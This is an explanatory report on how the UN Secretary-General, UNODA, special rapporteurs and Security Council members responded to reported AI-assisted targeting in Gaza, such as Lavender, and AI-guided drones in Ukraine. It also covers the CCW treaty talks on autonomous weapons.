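# UN responses to AI-enabled targeting in Gaza and Ukraine

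## The UN offices, the treaty talks and the weapons in question

Journalists and officials have reported that armed forces in the Gaza and Ukraine wars use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets and, in some cases, to strike them. On the disarmament side, the two UN offices that have responded most directly are the Secretary-General, António Guterres, in office from 2017 to the end of 2026, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), led by High Representative Izumi Nakamitsu. Both have commented on the wars and pressed governments to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, mainly through talks in Geneva.

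### What the two offices can do

Neither office can stop an army from using a weapon. The Secretary-General cannot ban one, send inspectors to examine an army's software or compel a government to answer questions about it. Governments make the rules. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members, which include Russia and the United States, can veto them. Guterres wrote in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy brief published in July 2023, that member states have "the primary responsibility and more capacities than any other actor" to change how the world handles peace and security, while the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, exists to serve all of them.

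The Secretary-General can address governments directly. He spoke by video to delegates in Geneva in November 2026, urging them to "take action to prevent the use and spread of these merciless weapons", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace. The General Assembly can ask him to collect governments' views on a weapon and report on them, and he can add his own recommendations. He and his staff can also bring governments together, but they need a mandate from states to open a formal process.

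He is also the depositary, or official keeper, of the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. If a party proposes a new protocol, he must write to all the other parties for their views, as the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains in a briefing for diplomats. The duty is clerical, and he cannot use it to propose a protocol himself.

UNODA describes its task as "substantive and organizational support" for governments setting disarmament norms, along with impartial information for governments, researchers, the media and the public. Its Geneva branch also houses the secretariat of the expert group on autonomous weapons, which circulates papers and supports the chair but has no vote. Russia, Ukraine and Israel all belong to the treaty that this branch services, so UNODA has a practical reason to be careful about what it says about any of them. Nakamitsu, as High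 Representative, can be blunter than her office's job description suggests, but governments are free to ignore her too.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. UNODA says its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or that strike civilians indiscriminately. It is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid excessive civilian harm. The convention itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in five protocols. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol, since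 states adopted it in 1995, before any army had used such a weapon. That precedent is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because the technology is already reaching the battlefield.

UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 states as parties to the convention. Since 2017 they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS). In 2018 and 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that human beings remain responsible for decisions to use them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the group's narrower mandate for 2024–26. The group was to draw up, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument",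 meaning the contents of a possible agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be a treaty or something else. It was not asked to investigate what any army had done in a particular war.

Decisions under the CCW are made by consensus, meaning they pass only if no party objects, so any one of the 128 parties can block them. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament project that monitors the meetings, complains that states have come to treat consensus as a veto. It recorded one drafting session in which Panama protested that a new draft had dropped references to "human intervention", which most delegations supported, for the sake of a very small group of states. The argument for consensus is that it helps keep the main military powers in the talks, since rules on weapons do little good if those powers stay outside them. But at the November 2026 review conference, Russian objections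 kept the word "negotiate" out of the final text, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

States can get around a single objector, at least at the start. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (65 or more) can call a negotiating conference, which would be open to every state. Governments could also move the subject to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate outside the UN, as the states behind the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines did. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still preferred the CCW.

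### One strike, two systems

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, leaving a person to approve the attack. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces identify targets in Iran during the airstrikes of February to April 2026. Other such systems suggest courses of action to commanders.

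An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of the GGE on LAWS expert group, similarly describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group agreed on that wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was final until everything was.

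A hypothetical strike illustrates the difference. An army is hunting for a mobile rocket launcher that fires from the edge of a town.

Suppose first that an armed force has a decision-support system. The software combines drone video, intercepted phone signals and records of earlier launches, and it marks a truck beside a warehouse as the probable launcher, perhaps with a score for the strength of the match. An officer sees the result on her screen. She still has to judge whether the truck is really the launcher, who is inside the warehouse, and whether the likely harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. She can send the drone back for another look, reject the recommendation or approve it. If she approves, a crew fires. She therefore makes a decision about this particular truck after the software selects it and before the attack.

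With an autonomous weapon, the same officer decides earlier. She loads a description of the launcher into an armed drone, marks out a search area, sets a one-hour limit and launches it. Over the town, the drone's software compares its sensor readings with the stored description. Human Rights Watch (2025) explains that such sensors may register camera images, radar signatures or heat shapes, and that after a match the weapon fires "without the need for approval or review by a human operator". The drone finds the truck by the warehouse and dives. The officer's last decision, made at launch, was to attack a type of vehicle within that area and hour, and she never decided on this particular truck. No one is in a position to notice if a bus has stopped next to it since the launch.

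The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is clearer on paper than in use. If an officer must approve every attack but has only twenty seconds for each of a hundred recommendations, her system still counts as decision support, though her approval may be little more than a formality. If a pilot picks out a tank on a screen and the drone's software steers the last kilometre after jamming cuts the radio link, the drone is not an autonomous weapon on a strict reading, because a person chose the target. A change of software might make it one. Nakamitsu made a similar point in *Navigating the Future of Warfare*, a late 2024 interview with Envoy Magazine, saying that people operate drones remotely but that drones with AI on board could become autonomous in identifying targets.

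Governments have argued for years over what the definition should cover. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that perform all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and they warn that a looser definition would include guided missiles. Most others, including Britain and Switzerland, think that "select" already includes "identify" and that adding the word may narrow the group's work too far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States have insisted on keeping "lethal", but most states would drop it because weapons that wound people or wreck buildings raise the same problems.

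The underlying issue in these disputes is human control, meaning the judgement and the power to intervene that a person keeps over an attack. Bruun and colleagues report that by 2025 most states in the group had accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but had not agreed on its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that humanitarian law already implies such control. The United States regards it as useful guidance for complying with the law but denies that the law already requires it.

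### The 2026 target

Guterres set out his position in *A New Agenda for Peace*, before the war in Gaza began but well over a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable". He recommended that states finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026. It would ban lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that armies cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. The same instrument was to regulate all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this structure two-tiered. News reports often shorten the proposal to a ban on "killer robots".

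In early October 2023, days before the Gaza war, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked world leaders to "launch negotiations" on a binding instrument and to "conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to the text in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2026 date was the deadline for finishing the negotiations, but later accounts are less precise. Human Rights Watch (2023) paraphrased the appeal as a call to "negotiate a new international treaty by 2026", which a hurried reader could take as a deadline for either starting or finishing. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), described 2026 as Guterres's deadline for "launching negotiations". The same article reports Nakamitsu recalling Guterres's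 hopes for a binding deal within the year, which fits the original wording better.

A government that opened treaty negotiations in December 2026 would have met the deadline in the Associated Press version but missed the one that Guterres set. In the 2024 interview, Nakamitsu said the treaty would "probably not" arrive by 2026 because the expert group had no mandate to negotiate, and states would first have to give it one.

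### Two tracks at the UN

The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, took up autonomous weapons in December 2023. Its resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), was modest and contained no ban. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to these weapons, stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns they raise, and asked the Secretary-General to gather views and write a report. The Assembly's voting record shows 152 states in favour, 4 against and 11 abstaining. That margin is evidence of broad concern, but the vote could not bind the CCW, where any party among the four opponents could block a decision. The Assembly has since kept to a supporting role. In resolution 80/57 of December 2025, it asked the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

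The General Assembly has a separate process for military AI in areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General for a report on the subject. A year later, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for resolution 80/58, which convened informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss that report.

In the 2024 interview, Nakamitsu explained the separation by saying that AI in the military domain is "a much larger topic" that includes intelligence analysis, logistics and supply chains as well as weapons. AI can make a weapon autonomous, but she said it is "not a prerequisite" for autonomy, so some autonomous weapons fall outside the larger topic. For example, a weapon that fires at any object with a certain radar signature could follow fixed rules and contain nothing that an engineer would call AI.

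Software that recommends targets to officers, as Lavender reportedly did for the Israeli army in Gaza, is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, so the treaty that Guterres wanted by 2026 would not obviously have covered it. *A New Agenda for Peace* separately recommended that states develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI through a multilateral process. Guterres set no deadline for this and did not ask that the result be binding.

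## The response to reports of AI targeting in Gaza

The public first learned of Lavender on 3 April 2024, six months into the war, from the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked directly with AI that generates targets. Guterres commented two days later, a group of UN human rights experts followed on 15 April, and Nakamitsu mentioned Lavender by name late that year. None of them claimed to have seen the software, so their remarks depend on the accuracy of the reporting.

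### What the officers described

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a program that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 according to how likely they are to be militants. The army gave it information on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then looked for these characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Outsiders do not know the full list of characteristics. But in a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommended building a similar "target machine" and gave examples of characteristics it could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

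A person with a high enough rating became a potential target, and the army set the threshold. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the list peaked at 37,000 people but that the number kept changing. On days when the army ran short of targets, it lowered the threshold. At times it also defined "Hamas operative" so broadly that the program marked police officers and civil defence workers.

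According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its results by hand and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. That check would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or was using a militant's old phone.

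A separate system, the Gospel, marks buildings rather than people. Another, Where's Daddy?, follows people already on a list and alerts an officer when one enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing, subject to a limit on expected civilian deaths. The officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and did not weigh each case separately.

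Some of the officers defended the targeting practices. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and another argued that in war there is no time to vet every junior militant. These remarks make it harder to dismiss the testimony as grievances, but they do not make the numbers in it more exact.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One officer working eight-hour days could finish the list in 26 days, and ten officers could finish it in under three. At an hour per person, a single officer would need more than eighteen years. With an error rate of 10 percent, the software would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the people on the list.

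This is an illustration, not an estimate of casualties. The list had 37,000 people on it at its longest, and the army did not necessarily attack all of them. Strikes on homes also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on any list. It is unclear what the army counted as an error. Abraham describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere he treats the 10 percent as people outside its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry might be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing, and membership of the military wing is what matters in law. The error rate probably also rose whenever the army lowered the threshold.

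### The Israeli reply and what outsiders could check

In its reply to The Guardian, which had also reported the officers' accounts, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people cleared for attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to check every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. On 7 April, an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender, according to UPI (2024).

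The two accounts are more compatible than the denial suggests. A database that cross-references intelligence could supply data for a rating, and a directive that requires checks does not show that officers carried them out. The remaining dispute is whether the software predicts who is a militant and whether people really reviewed its results.

The best evidence against the denial about prediction comes from the Israeli military itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The presentation described a method called positive unlabeled learning, in which developers start with a group of people whom the military already suspects and a much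 larger population whose status is unconfirmed. The algorithm identifies what distinguishes the suspects and searches the population for others like them. Because it has no confirmed civilians to learn from, it may treat an innocent habit, such as changing phones often during a war, as a sign of guilt.

Outsiders have much less evidence about the quality of human review. Six officers described a practice that conflicts with the directives the army cites. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the same head of AI insisted that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions, but he spoke before the war, so he could not have been describing what officers did during it.

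The Gospel is the least disputed of the systems. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported in December 2023 that the military said it was using the Gospel to select many targets in real time and credited it with reducing civilian casualties. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on an international law blog, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. On Where's Daddy?, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Abraham described, but could not confirm further technical details.

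The organisation also studied a fourth tool, which tracks mobile phones to monitor whether residents have left parts of Gaza. In May 2024 it found what looked like data from this system in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently posted there by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Phone masts give only a rough location, and many residents had no electricity to charge their phones, so a commander could wrongly conclude that a neighbourhood was empty. The researchers could not confirm where the data came from or how the military had used it.

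They could not document when or where the Israeli army used any of the four tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. They concluded that the tools risked leading Israeli forces to break humanitarian law, and that acting on the results of Lavender or the Gospel without enough scrutiny would violate that law if it harmed civilians. They did not classify the tools as autonomous weapons, because a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out.

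The figures of 37,000, 10 percent and 20 seconds still rest on the word of Abraham's sources. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024), published in Fortune at the time, said the magazine could not verify them. Some months later, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, said nobody could fully judge the claims unless the IDF opened its systems to inspection. It still argued that the evidence suggested the IDF used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

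### Guterres on 5 April 2024

In *Secretary-General's press encounter on Gaza*, Guterres (2024) spoke to reporters in New York as the war reached six months, mostly about civilian deaths, hunger, blocked aid and the killing of humanitarian workers. In four sentences on AI, he said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that the Israeli bombing campaign included AI "as a tool in the identification of targets", particularly in crowded residential areas, "resulting in a high level of civilian casualties". He did not name Lavender or +972, or repeat any of the investigation's figures. The Times of Israel's *UN chief 'deeply troubled' by reports Israel using AI to identify Gaza* linked his remarks to the investigation and included the Israeli denial.

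Part of what Guterres said was hardly controversial. The military had already said that it used the Gospel to find targets, and it had told Abraham that its programs were "auxiliary tools" for officers, which is close to Guterres's own description. His remarks about casualties went further. Their wording attributed the claim to the reports, but a listener could easily take it as his own judgement that AI had caused the deaths, which nobody had established. Unguided bombs, a high limit on civilian deaths and a practice of striking people at home could have caused very heavy casualties however the army had chosen its targets.

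He then said that "no part of life and death decisions" that affect entire families should go to "the cold calculation of algorithms". Taken literally, this principle rules out having software draw up a list of people, even if an officer approves each name, which a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow.

Guterres did not say what he meant by "delegated", and how much his statement rules out depends on the answer. An officer who reviews the intercepted calls behind a rating and makes up her own mind has arguably delegated nothing. An officer who treats the rating as an order, as Abraham's sources say the army asked them to do, has handed over the most important part of the decision. If only the second officer is delegating, Guterres condemned the reported use of Lavender but not every AI decision-support system. If both are, his statement would go well beyond his formal recommendations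 of 2023, in which he asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 but only for norms on other military AI.

None of the three reporters who questioned Guterres asked about AI targeting. They asked about an investigation into the deaths of aid workers, the reopening of the Erez crossing, the legal force of a Security Council resolution and the punishment of Israeli officers. The questions about the investigation and the officers concerned an Israeli strike that had killed seven employees of World Central Kitchen, a food charity, earlier that week. Guterres wanted independent investigations and an explanation of why each of the 196 humanitarian workers killed in the war had died. He also wanted changes to the strategy and procedures that he believed allowed such mistakes to recur. Targeting software might count as one of those procedures, but he did not make that link or ask anyone to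 investigate Lavender.

Critics can fairly object that the UN Secretary-General lent his authority to anonymous testimony that nobody had verified. He also left out Israel's denial, which was public by 4 April. His defenders can answer that he never presented the reports as findings. He had no practical way to check them, since the evidence was on Israeli military computers, and they still have not been independently confirmed.

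The defence is the stronger of the two, but it covers only the first sentence, where "reports" qualifies the claim about what the army did. When he went on to speak of "cold calculation" and a war "on an industrial level", he dropped the qualification and spoke as though the account were true. He could have briefly mentioned the denial and asked Israel to let outsiders examine the system. Israel might well have refused, but he called for an investigation in the case of the aid workers even though he told reporters it could work only if the Israeli authorities cooperated.

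### The independent experts

Ten days later, five UN special rapporteurs issued a much more detailed statement. They named the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, and said the revelations, "if proven true", helped to explain the number of deaths and the destruction of homes in Gaza. They objected in particular to the reported bombing of family homes at night with unguided munitions.

The Human Rights Council, a body of member states, appoints special rapporteurs to monitor a country or a subject. According to the UN press release, they are unpaid, are not UN staff and serve in their individual capacity. They do not speak for the Secretary-General, who is not responsible for what they write. They are easily mistaken for UN officials because they hold UN titles and their statements appear on UN websites. UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* (2024) noted that the experts were not UN staff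 and described the use of AI as "alleged".

The experts were less careful with casualty figures. They said that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", had occurred in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to have relied most on AI. Abraham had given nearly the same figure, but as a share of all Palestinians killed. The figure came from Gaza's health ministry, whose totals do not separate civilians from combatants. The timing at most suggests that the use of AI increased the number of deaths, because the first six weeks also had the heaviest bombing and, according to the officers, the loosest limits on civilian deaths.

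### Nakamitsu on Lavender

Nakamitsu was as cautious as Guterres about the evidence but more specific about the system. In her late 2024 interview with Envoy Magazine, she said that Lavender "is reported as an AI system which identifies the locations of Hamas operatives". Her description does not match Abraham's investigation, in which Lavender rates people as likely militants, and Where's Daddy? and similar programs detect when they are at home. Human Rights Watch describes the systems' roles in the same way as Abraham.

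The slip matters because the two tasks go wrong in different ways. A mistake by Lavender may lead the army to hunt a civilian, while a mistake by a tracking program may lead it to bomb a house that a correctly identified militant has left, or one where his son is carrying his phone. Someone who knew Lavender only from Nakamitsu's description would miss the investigation's most disturbing claim, that software was deciding who counted as a militant.

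In the same interview, she also said that armies with the political will could use AI to avoid civilian casualties, and she complained that people paid too little attention to such uses. The Israeli military had made a similar claim about the Gospel. Outsiders cannot easily test either claim without records of which targets the software proposed, which ones officers rejected and who died in the resulting strikes.

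### Later UN reports

Later UN documents added stronger conclusions but little new evidence about the software. The UN's *Report of the Special Committee to Investigate Israeli Practices* (2024), published in September, was written by a committee of three member states, Malaysia, Senegal and Sri Lanka. The General Assembly set up the committee in 1968, and Israel has never allowed it into the occupied territories. The committee based its paragraph on AI on "credible media reports" and wrote that soldiers "reportedly" authorised strikes within seconds. It nevertheless concluded that the approach "systematically disregards" Israel's duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Guterres passed the report to the General Assembly, as the procedure requires, which does not imply that he endorsed it.

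In the UN press release of November 2024, the committee dropped its earlier caution and referred to "AI-assisted targeting, with minimal human oversight" as fact. Its chair, Peter Mohan Maithri Pieris of Sri Lanka, told delegates the same when he presented the report, according to a UN summary of the meeting. The report did not describe any inspection of the software that would justify the change.

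*Domicide* (Rajagopal, 2026), a report to the Human Rights Council on the destruction of housing, returned to the subject. Balakrishnan Rajagopal, the special rapporteur on housing, was one of the five experts who signed the April 2024 statement. He asked to visit Israel and the occupied territories in February 2025 and received no answer. His account of Lavender repeats the figure of 37,000 and the limits on civilian deaths, and his discussion of the three systems cites the experts' 2024 press release and +972. The same claims appear in three UN documents, but all three depend heavily on the same journalism, so they do not independently confirm one another.

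Rajagopal asked states to "cease and prohibit relying on artificial intelligence for targeting during combat operations", which comes close to a literal reading of Guterres's "no part". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the UN's informal exchanges that June, was more limited. It called for a moratorium on AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until governments put safeguards in place, and for immediate disclosure of how armies use AI when they apply force.

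## Ukraine and the general warnings about military AI

Israel's reported systems suggest whom or what to strike before an attack. In the Ukraine war, much of the AI that worries diplomats runs on drones during the last seconds of flight. This AI is closer than Israel's systems to the autonomous weapons that Guterres wants governments to restrict, but he has said much less about it.

### AI on board the drone

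Russia and Ukraine both rely on small attack drones that a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot needs a radio link, which the other side tries to jam. The signal also tends to fail just before impact, as the drone drops low behind trees or buildings.

Terminal guidance can avoid this problem by taking over for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle in the video, and the software stores the appearance of that part of the picture, searches each new frame for the same shape and steers to keep it in the centre. If the link then fails, the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle. UNRIC (2025), the UN's information centre for Western Europe, lists this among the current military uses of AI but does not link it to a particular war. It notes that such guidance makes strikes more accurate but "shifts critical judgments away from human operators".

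If the link is lost after a pilot has marked the target, the main effect is that the pilot can no longer call off the strike, for example if a targeted truck turns out to be an ambulance or a family walks up to it.

Engineers train target recognition software on many images of tanks, guns and trucks until it can pick them out in new video. The software may only draw a box on the pilot's screen, or it may steer the drone towards a target without anyone confirming the choice, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. A video of the strike may not show whether the pilot or the software was steering.

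Both armies also need software that combines information from many sources. Ukraine's Delta system, for example, puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers onto a shared map. Such software is the war's closest parallel to the reported Israeli practice, because it helps people find targets and leaves the attack to them.

Most of the evidence on how much of the fighting is autonomous comes from people with a stake in the answer. Nakamitsu said in late 2024 that people operated the drones remotely. In April 2025, Ukraine's government told the UN that competition over military AI risked bringing about fully autonomous weapons, which implies that it did not yet regard them as normal. That September, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the General Assembly that it was "only a matter of time" before drones attacked people "all by themselves", UNRIC reported. He was urging other governments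 to act, and he had no reason to advertise what Ukraine's own drones could do. Russia told the UN in April 2025 that "existing highly automated military systems" did not belong in a special category needing urgent restrictions. It did not say which systems it meant or whether it had used them in Ukraine.

Together, these statements suggest that in 2025 people still chose most targets and software increasingly finished the attack. They give no proportions, and software updates can quickly make them outdated.

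### The missing statement on Ukraine

Nakamitsu brought up automatic targeting in Ukraine in her late 2024 interview with Envoy Magazine. UNODA officials have also briefed the Security Council many times on the weapons that other countries send to the two sides, including uncrewed aircraft. Those briefings are about arms transfers, which are a separate issue from how a drone finds its target, and a drone can be deadly without AI.

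Guterres appears to have made no statement on AI in Ukraine comparable to his April 2024 statement on Gaza. This may be because there was no story about Ukraine like the Lavender investigation in Gaza, which named a system, gave figures and linked them to the deaths of families at home. He was also due to speak to reporters about the war in Gaza two days after that investigation appeared. News of AI in Ukraine has come out gradually, often from manufacturers and armies promoting their equipment, and much of it concerns strikes on tanks and guns, which are lawful targets. Fear of offending Russia is a poor explanation, since he has repeatedly called the invasion a violation of the UN Charter.

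Politics may also have played a part. Both armies use these drones, so a warning about them would have applied to Ukraine, the invaded country, as well as to Russia. The difference does not amount to a UN finding that Israel's use of AI was worse than Russia's, and Guterres has made no such comparison.

### "Testing grounds"

Guterres warned the Security Council about military AI in general terms, without naming a conflict. On 19 December 2024 he told its members that "recent conflicts have become testing grounds for AI military applications", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). He said algorithms had "reportedly" already played a part in life-and-death decisions, from intelligence assessments to the selection of targets. Most of the speech was about other subjects, including deepfakes, cyberattacks, nuclear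 weapons and the energy that data centres consume.

He renewed his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and for "new prohibitions and restrictions" by 2026. He then said that no country should use military AI in ways that violate international law, and that this "includes relying on AI to select or engage targets autonomously". The word "or" extends the statement to software that only selects targets, so an army that treated Lavender's list as an order might fall under it. He was also describing existing law in a way that several governments dispute.

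In his speech to the Council on 24 September 2025, he set out a clearer programme. According to UNRIC, he asked for human control over the use of force, regulation that includes legal reviews and human accountability, protection against AI-made deception, and help for countries with little AI capacity. He again called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. He also said human control and judgement "must be preserved in every use of force", a standard that covers officers approving a target list as well as drones. The UN's own summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, attributes no remark about a particular war to him.

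Governments were left to name the wars, and few did. At the December 2024 meeting, Slovenia's representative said the risks were "a reality in contemporary conflicts, such as in Gaza". She then repeated Guterres's April 2024 remarks almost phrase by phrase, which gave them a government's support but added no new information.

In the official record of the Security Council debate, Guyana's delegate spoke of "the Middle East" and of reports that armed forces had monitored civilians and sometimes attacked them "using drone technology". Her remark about weapons that select their own targets came in a separate paragraph and was not about any particular place. A UN press summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, lists her among the speakers worried about AI in the Occupied Palestinian Territory and adds in the same sentence that armies were programming AI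 weapons to select targets without further human authorisation. This could be misread as Guyana accusing Israel of using autonomous weapons there.

Nobody at that meeting mentioned Ukraine, although Russia's full-scale invasion was almost three years old and Russia's ambassador was in the room. Nine months later, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, told the Council that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become "testing grounds" for the military use of new technologies. She took the phrase from Guterres, who had not named those places. "New technologies" is broader than AI, however, and the UN summary gives no details of what she thought armies were testing in each place.

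The most specific allegation in September 2025 concerned the recent fighting between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said it was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Pakistan was a party to the fighting, so his claim needs the same caution as a Russian or Ukrainian one.

### Should the Council make rules?

At a Security Council meeting in December 2024, the United States supported a role for the Council in governing AI. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, presided and argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and should now adapt to AI. He wanted its members to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms". He also pointed to guidelines for military AI that nearly 60 governments had accepted at American urging.

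Nine months later, after a change of president, the American representative told the Council that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He said that too much regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes it more likely that someone will use these tools for "tyranny and conquest". According to the United Nations summary, he objected to the global governance of AI in general and did not defend any particular military use.

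Russia's position was steadier. Its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, told the December 2024 meeting that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to confine the discussion to the Council. He accused the United States of imposing rules on others while exempting itself, and cited its recent blacklisting of NtechLab, a Russian facial recognition company. He said that military questions belonged with the expert group in Geneva, that the group had not yet agreed even on basic terms, and that it was too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

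Nebenzia had a point in objecting to the Council as the forum. Rules written by its fifteen members would look illegitimate to many other states, particularly if the five permanent members could veto any attempt to enforce the rules against themselves. But the forum he preferred, in Geneva, works by consensus, so Russia could block an agreement there too. He also called any rules premature, so his proposal to send the subject to Geneva was close to asking for no rules.

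Most supporters of a Council role wanted less than Blinken did. Switzerland argued that the countries leading AI development have a special responsibility because they sit on the Council. Slovenia asked members to take up AI within the Council's existing mandates and in its regional discussions. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, went further in September 2025, saying that the Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict. Algeria wanted a binding framework "now" but did not insist that the Council write it. It cited the recent UN agreement on a cybercrime convention as evidence that governments could still make treaties.

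Slovenia's proposal is the hardest for Russia or the United States to argue against. If the Council is already discussing a war, how an army picks its targets in that war is part of the subject, and asking about it does not create a new rule. The obstacle is political, because the United States has protected Israel in the Council and Russia protects itself. Members could raise Gaza or Ukraine but would struggle to agree on any action.

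### The Secretary-General's report

Guterres's fullest treatment of military AI is his June 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (United Nations, 2025). Bruun and colleagues note that it was the first report on the subject by a Secretary-General. Because it focused on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons, it was the natural place to address systems like Lavender.

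UNODA invited governments in February 2025 to send their views, and 31 states and the European Union replied by the April deadline. The body of the report summarises what states wrote, usually without naming them, and only the last twelve paragraphs are Guterres's own observations. The annexes reproduce the replies in full, along with those of the Red Cross, campaign groups, researchers and Microsoft. Israel, Russia and Ukraine replied. The United States did not reply in time, and neither did the State of Palestine, which was entitled to reply as an observer state.

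Readers have confused these parts of the report. UNRIC attributes to it a list of current uses of military AI that includes strike recommendations and databases linking people to armed groups, which sounds very much like Gaza. The list does not appear in the summary of states' views or in Guterres's conclusions. If it comes from one of the annexed submissions, it has only the authority of whoever submitted it.

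Several states thought AI targeting could help an army distinguish civilians from combatants, and some suggested that it could make civilian deaths easier to investigate. States also warned of errors in selecting targets, biased data, operators who trust the machine too much, and less time to decide. Abraham's sources described these faults in Gaza, but the summary refers to them as general risks.

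Guterres took a similar line in his own paragraphs. He accepted that AI could make military operations more accurate and reduce human error, but wrote that "reported uses of AI in present-day conflicts raise concerns regarding human control" and about fighting in densely populated areas. He named no conflict, though the reference to densely populated areas recalls his remarks on Gaza. The tone is much milder than in April 2024, when he wanted algorithms to have "no part" in life-and-death decisions affecting families. He did repeat that machines with the "power and discretion" to take human lives are morally repugnant, but that description fits an autonomous weapon better than software whose results an officer has to approve.

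Three of the governments fighting in the two wars replied, but only Ukraine mentioned its own war. It accused Russia of systematically violating the laws of war and said that it developed military AI only for self-defence. It also warned against moving too fast, because "underdeveloped AI" with poor target identification could kill more civilians. Ukraine did not say whether any of its own weapons had that fault.

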